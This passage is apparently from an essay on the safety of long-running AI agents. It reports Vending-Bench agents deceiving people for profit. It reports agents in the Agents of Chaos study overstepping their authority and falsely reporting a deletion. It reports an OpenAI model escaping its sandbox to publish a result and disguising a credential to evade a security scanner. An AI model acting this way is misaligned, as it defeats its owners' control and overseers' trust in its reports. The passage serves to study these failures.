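For a simulated year, the agents kept to the goal of making money but used means that a real owner would probably forbid, which is almost the opposite of goal drift. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, and Fable 5 partly returned to the old behaviour. An agent's balance therefore reflects both its ability to run a business for a year and its willingness to deceive people.

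The simulation may also affect how agents behave. In one example from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model decides against fixing prices with a competitor because doing so is "probably against the rules", and elsewhere it considers punishments that the simulation might contain. A model that behaves well because it expects a penalty might behave worse where it expects none, and having real customers might improve the behavior of a model that cheats because it believes nobody is affected. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in offices and let agents make the business decisions (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

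### Two weeks with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, all in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. The agents had e-mail accounts, access to a chat service and permission to run commands. They kept their instructions and memories in files they could edit. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but anyone in the group could talk to it.

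Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe 16 cases. Something went wrong in ten of them, the researchers' attempts to cause trouble failed in five, and in the remaining case two agents helped each other solve a technical problem. The software was at an early stage, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents acted mostly in response to messages from people. The study is therefore weak evidence about long stretches of unsupervised work, but better evidence about what happens to an agent's state over several days when many people can add to it.

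In one case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the e-mail containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. When she insisted, it suggested resetting the whole account, asked her to confirm, and then reset it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mail provider's website and found the e-mail still there. Ash had deleted only its own access to the mailbox, which the owner had to set up again.

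The plan was out of proportion to the problem and didn't solve it. The agent also recorded a deletion that had not happened, so its state was wrong afterwards. Ash did ask for permission twice, but from someone who had no authority to give it. The evidence for these events is strong because the researchers published the conversations, and the owner checked the mailbox directly instead of relying on the agent's account.

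In another case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the existing channel, Ash compared the permanent user IDs and refused to obey him. When he opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash could not see the earlier conversation. It accepted him as its owner and deleted the files that held its memories and instructions. The harness had started a new context without the evidence of impersonation, whereas in compaction a summary can drop such information.

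An agent can also carry forward too much. One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him and to store a link to it in its memory. The document was on a website where he could edit it at any time. He later added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash followed them when reminded of the date. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and it removed members from the chat server because the document listed them as banned. Constraint pinning would not help here, and could do harm if the harness pinned a file that an outsider can edit.

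Some of the failures were small. Two agents told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a single run of Vending-Bench uses. When asked to watch a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete and left them running, which could have used more computing resources.

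The agents also resisted some determined attempts. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that claimed special privileges. Another refused to alter stored e-mails, although it was technically able to. Ash agreed to leave the chat server after a researcher pressed it for over an hour, but changed course as soon as its owner told it to stay. In that case, the agent still deferred to its owner after a long conversation with someone else.

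### OpenAI's long-running model

The people in *Agents of Chaos* set out to cause trouble, but an agent can also exceed its authority without encouragement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

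During limited internal use, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to report results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the contest instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code website. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result.

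OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the method, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 produced in another company's test. The disclosure was therefore irreversible in the sense used in the models of recovery.

The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, which would be a failure of state, or it may have given the contest's instructions priority, which would be a failure of goal. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. This makes forgetting a plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't connect that finding to this incident. Forgetting also wouldn't fully excuse the model, because the sandbox itself was a sign that it wasn't supposed to have outside access.

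Forgetting is a much weaker explanation for a second incident. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the grading system. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It explained in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so it clearly knew about the restriction.

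OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. Like Cordon's check of a whole task, the monitor could catch violations that no single step reveals. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

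There is little evidence that these measures worked. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, but it gives no numbers. The replays did not always unfold as the original situations had, so the model may sometimes have taken fewer unwanted actions for the safeguards to catch. OpenAI judged all the missed actions low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

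### Persistence and authority

Earlier OpenAI models did not publish anything in the contest. They tried less persistently, failed to find a way out of the sandbox and gave up on that part of the task. Their behaviour complied with the restriction, but they might have broken it if they had been able to. A good safety record from a model that gives up early is therefore poor evidence of how a more persistent successor will behave.

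An agent that keeps trying can be much more likely to get past a restriction than an equally skilled agent that stops early. Suppose two agents each make one attempt a minute, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. An agent that stops after three attempts succeeds 6% of the time, while one that continues for an hour succeeds 70% of the time. A three-minute test would find no difference between them.

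Many of the 2025 vending agents, however, lacked persistence. To recover from an error, an agent has to try another approach, and the model that disguised its credential did this too. Whether persistence is good or bad depends on whether the agent had permission for the approach it took, not on how many attempts it made.

| | Within its authority | Beyond its authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps going | Gemini 2.0 Flash rereads its e-mail after a failed attempt to restock, then has the machine filled. | OpenAI's model finds a way out of its sandbox and publishes a result. |
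| The agent stops | An agent sets a rejected batch aside and asks its user what to do. | Claude 3.5 Sonnet declares its business closed, which nobody had asked it to do. |

The same distinction applies in the migration of customer records when the new database rejects batch 35 at step 173. The agent may convert the records again, look for a fault in its own work or try a smaller batch, up to 50 times if necessary, but changing the payments tables even once is wrong. If no permitted option works, the robust choice is to stop, although a test that counts only finished migrations would record this as a failure.

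Training can make the problem worse if it rewards completed tasks without checking how the agent completed them. The agent then treats a restriction like any other obstacle. Making an agent less persistent would reduce violations, but it would also leave the agent able to solve fewer difficult problems. Limits outside the model partly avoid this tradeoff, because the agent can still be fully persistent with the tools it is allowed to use. But those limits have to withstand many more attempts than before, as the hour spent on OpenAI's sandbox shows.

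### What incidents cannot establish

An incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. OpenAI describes striking failures without stating how many runs the model made. Two failures would be a rate of 2% in 100 runs, but 0.002% in 100,000. The events are credible because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own model, but the company also decides which ones to publish.

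Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. A rate can't be calculated from the ten failures and five unsuccessful attacks they report, because they did not record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner without success before one of them thought of opening a new channel.

Incidents also lack a comparison group. The earlier models in OpenAI's contest provide a rough one, but they differed from the new model in ability as well as in persistence. To show that long runs cause violations, a tester would have to give the same model the same task with several time limits. In response to the violations, OpenAI introduced new training, a monitor and better information for users at the same time, so the later improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

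People can misidentify the cause of an incident even when they watch it happen. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers could correct their mistake because they had a record of the conversation. Without it, they might have reported the episode as an example of agents that could not stop.

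A saved copy of the agent's context and environment would allow a better investigation. A tester could restart OpenAI's model many times from just before it began to look for a way out of the sandbox, repeating the instruction about Slack at that point in half of the runs. If the repetition prevented most of the violations, the model had probably lost track of the rule. If it made no difference, a better memory would not have stopped the model.
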